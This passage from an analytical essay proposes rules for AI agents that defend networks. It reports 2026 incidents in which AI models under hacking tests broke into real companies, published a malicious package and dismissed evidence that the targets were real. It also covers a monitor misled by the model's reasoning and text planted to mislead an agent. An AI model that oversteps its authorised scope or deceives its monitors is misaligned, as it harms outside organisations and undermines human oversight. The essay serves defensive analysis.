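The line is in roughly the right place, but it is not enough on its own. A company doesn't need a government's permission to cancel its own logins, so advance authorisation matters mostly to providers and cloud companies, whose actions affect customers. Even a reversible step on a system the defender controls can do great harm, as Microsoft's redirection of No-IP's domains did, so the authorisation should also limit how many people a step may affect. Requiring government approval for the remaining actions establishes who decides but not which test they should apply. In the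 full article, published by CEPA, an American think tank, Baldoni adds that governments need enough technical expertise to judge what companies tell them.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) calls for the EU to monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. Monitoring could give officials some of the knowledge that Baldoni's plan requires. A joint guide to AI agents, announced by the NSA and allied agencies, calls human oversight essential. But oversight can mean approving each action, approving a category of actions beforehand or being able to interrupt the agent. Asking a tired technician to approve 200 actions a night, using only evidence the agent has selected, may be less safe than letting the agent take three well-tested actions by itself.

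Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need agents that can attack, because only these can predict at scale how AI attackers will behave. The offensive agents would stay in audited practice networks, and researchers would use what they learned there to train separate agents that can only defend. This separation is attractive if the offensive agents really can't leave the practice networks, because a defending agent that can't hack is less likely to hack the wrong company.

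The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closer to rules of engagement for an individual agent. It recommends instructions that state the agent's task, its limits and any rules of engagement, along with a written policy for defined scenarios that software enforces. Agents should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, ideally one that allows connections only to listed addresses. Organisations should be able to stop an agent quickly and give outsiders a way to report that it has harmed them. All of these measures would also suit a defending agent.

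### A decision procedure

These proposals, combined with the tests of discrimination, necessity and proportionality, suggest the following procedure for a defending agent:

1. Confirm the attack. One reliable alarm is enough for a cheap, reversible step on the defender's own network. Anything that affects outsiders needs a second piece of evidence that the attacker could not have planted.
2. Check ownership. Find out who has the right to administer every system that the response would touch. If it belongs to someone else, or if the owner is unknown, the agent may only report what it has found.
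3. Choose the least harmful step that is likely to work. The agent picks from a short list that people have tested. Following Denning and Strawser's exception, the list leaves out any step that could disable a system on which lives depend.
4. Set a time limit. A person must review the step by a fixed time, and a restriction on an outsider ends then unless the reviewer renews it. A stolen password should not start working again just because nobody looked, so its owner gets a new one.
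5. Log the decision. Before acting, the agent records the evidence, the chosen step and the milder steps it rejected, in a file that it can't edit.
6. Notify people. The agent alerts the technician on duty, anyone who will lose service, and the company whose computer seems to be attacking. It uses a channel that the intruder is unlikely to be able to read.
7. Stop if the facts change. The agent repeats the first two checks before each further action. A separate program blocks any action that is not on the list.
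8. Repair wrongful harm. The defender restores what it interrupted, explains the mistake to the people affected and compensates them without waiting for a lawsuit.

At the pharmacy, the intruder is copying 3,000 records a minute. It is using the accountant's login from an unfamiliar address at 2:40 on a Sunday morning, and has just opened a decoy database that no employee uses. The pharmacy administers the login and the real database, but the records are going to a cloud server whose owner is unknown. The agent therefore cancels the login, closes the connection, telephones the technician and sends a report to the cloud company. The intruder gets 1,000 records if this takes 20 seconds, but would get 45,000 if the agent had to wait 15 minutes for the technician's approval.

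The technician then finds that the ordering software used the same login to contact the wholesaler, and gives the software its own login. Two customers' medicines have missed the night delivery, so the pharmacy pays for a courier.

The procedure does nothing about the 1,000 records on the clinic's server. Suppose they include HIV prescriptions, the thief threatens to publish them by noon, and nobody at the cloud company reads reports on Sundays. The defending agent has the server's password and could delete the records in a second, but it must leave them there. If the thief has made no other copy, this rule protects a server while 1,000 people lose their privacy. The rule still seems right, because the agent can't find out whether there is another copy or what else it might destroy. But it is tolerable only if cloud companies or the authorities can respond on a Sunday.

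This procedure also works poorly against slow theft. An intruder who copies ten records an hour during office hours might never set off an alarm that counts as confirmation.

A more basic weakness is that the agent itself carries out the first two checks. An intruder could plant text in a customer's address field stating that the transfer is an authorised backup, and the agent might accept this as true. The agent could also make reasoning errors without any interference. It might conclude that a server holding the pharmacy's records is the pharmacy's to deal with, and that finding the password amounts to permission. Several leading models made similar mistakes in 2026.

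### Models that entered real companies during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests of hacking ability. An outside company, Irregular, ran or supplied the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models had not broken out of a sealed environment, whereas OpenAI's had done so before the Hugging Face intrusion.

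Anthropic has published by far the most detail. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In each test, the instructions told the model to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. They said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

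The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on. It mostly assumed that a company it could reach must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
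- An internal research model entered an unrelated company's systems, then concluded that they were real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Mythos 5 discounted the most evidence. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the year were both genuine. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

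In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. In September it instead attributed them to two forms of misalignment, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It found no sign that the models concealed their actions, worked together or pursued goals beyond the task.

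An experiment supports the new judgement. Anthropic took the results that the original Mythos 5 had seen and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but usually did not while it was busy with the task.

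Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the package, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using the original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

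These replays also weaken the most reassuring part of the July account. The research model that had stopped by itself continued its attack in most of the replays, so it may have stopped by chance.

Less is public about the other two companies. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had attacked an outside organisation during a test, according to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model also changed the organisation's internal systems. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration.

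*Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May because it treated them as within the scope of its test. Google's Heather Adkins said that the model stopped in all three cases when it identified the companies as real. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's reruns show why the same situation needs testing many times.

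These incidents are not enough to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's three original incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is misleadingly low if few of the runs had a working connection. The behaviour might also be much rarer in ordinary work, where nobody tells a model to attack anything. Anthropic believes it is, and adds that the safeguards on its public models provide further protection.

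### Agents with permission to act outside their own network

An agent with permission to hack back would work in conditions much more like these tests than like ordinary office work. Its operator would instruct it to break into something and would have to remove some of the usual safeguards, which exist to prevent break-ins. The participants in the US programme of August 2026 would need written approval for each operation, but an agent could still wrongly conclude that the approval covers a machine it finds along the way.

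Such an agent would at least have accurate information that it was on the real internet. This is an important difference from the models in the tests, which had received false information, but it isn't enough to keep an agent within its limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

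Writing the limits into the agent's instructions helps only for a while. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope at points where Mythos 5 was about to do harm. These are the shares of replays in which the model stopped:

| Steps the model had taken since the reminder | Replays in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

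The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the one with Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. A program could repeat the reminder before every action, but a 90% success rate is still too low. If a model faced ten separate temptations during an operation and had a 90% chance of resisting each, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might be more careful in reality. But even if the real rate were a tenth as high, it would be 3%, which is a lot for an agent that breaks into computers every day. To show that the rate was below 1%, testers would need about 300 independent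 trials without a violation.

The limits therefore have to work even when the agent ignores them. A gateway that allows connections only to the one approved server would have prevented all these incidents. Former CISA official Matt Hartman, quoted in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), recommends monitoring agents and restricting their permissions, and accepts that this sacrifices some capability and speed. That loss weakens the argument from speed, since an agent that must wait for approval to contact a new address can't chase an intruder from host to host.

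A monitor should also judge what an agent does without relying on its explanation. Anthropic found that one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably in tests. The Opus 4.6 incident suggests that an agent also needs an easy way to give up. An agent that can finish only by succeeding has a reason to look for another target when it can't reach the proper one.

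The incidents also raise a problem for Zhuo and colleagues' plan, which relies on keeping offensive agents in closed practice networks. The networks in the incidents were supposed to be closed too. Anthropic had not noticed the problem for months, and neither had the first two affected organisations it reached. An easy precaution would be to test regularly whether the network can connect to the outside, before any agent runs there.

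On this evidence, agents can reasonably take short, reversible steps on their operator's own network without approval. Outside that network, it seems defensible at most to let an agent run approved commands on one named machine, with a gateway that prevents it from reaching any other.

### When two automated defenders meet

Even an agent that keeps to its limits can start a conflict if another company's defending agent misunderstands its actions. Suppose the pharmacy puts a beacon in a false customer file, and a thief uploads the file to a public website. A security company's scanner automatically downloads and opens the file to check for malware. The beacon reports the scanner's address, and the pharmacy's agent concludes that it has found the thief. If it probes that address, the security company's defending agent detects an unexplained intrusion attempt and responds, which leaves each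 agent with real evidence that the other is hostile.

Mythos 5's confusion about the scanners is modest evidence that an AI agent can misread automated defenders in this way, though in that case the agent was the attacker and the scanners did not strike back. An Atlantic Council report finds that military AI can worsen the existing risks of accidents and inadvertent escalation. However, its workshop asked people to rank responses to an imaginary drone attack, which is very different from two programs responding to each other within seconds. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* noted that fear of an accidental war was one of the main objections to MonsterMind.

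Proportionality alone doesn't prevent escalation. Suppose each of two agents tries to do exactly as much harm as it has suffered, but overestimates its own losses by 20%. Each exchange (one response from each side) then multiplies the harm by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. After ten exchanges, the harm is about 38 times what it was at the start. If each exchange takes four seconds, this happens in 40 seconds, and each agent's log records all of its responses as proportionate.

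Something similar has happened with prices. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that set their prices based on each other's. One charged slightly less than the other, which charged about 27% more than the first, so the price of a biology book about flies rose to more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

A limit on the number of automatic responses would stop such a spiral. The pharmacy's agent could send one report to the other company and then wait for a person, however the other side reacted. Signed agent identifiers would also help, because each agent could use them to find a phone number for the other's operator. Keeping automatic responses inside each defender's own network is a better safeguard, since it works even if the other company has taken no precautions. If two agents that can only block mistake each other for attackers, their companies lose contact until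 someone phones the other side.
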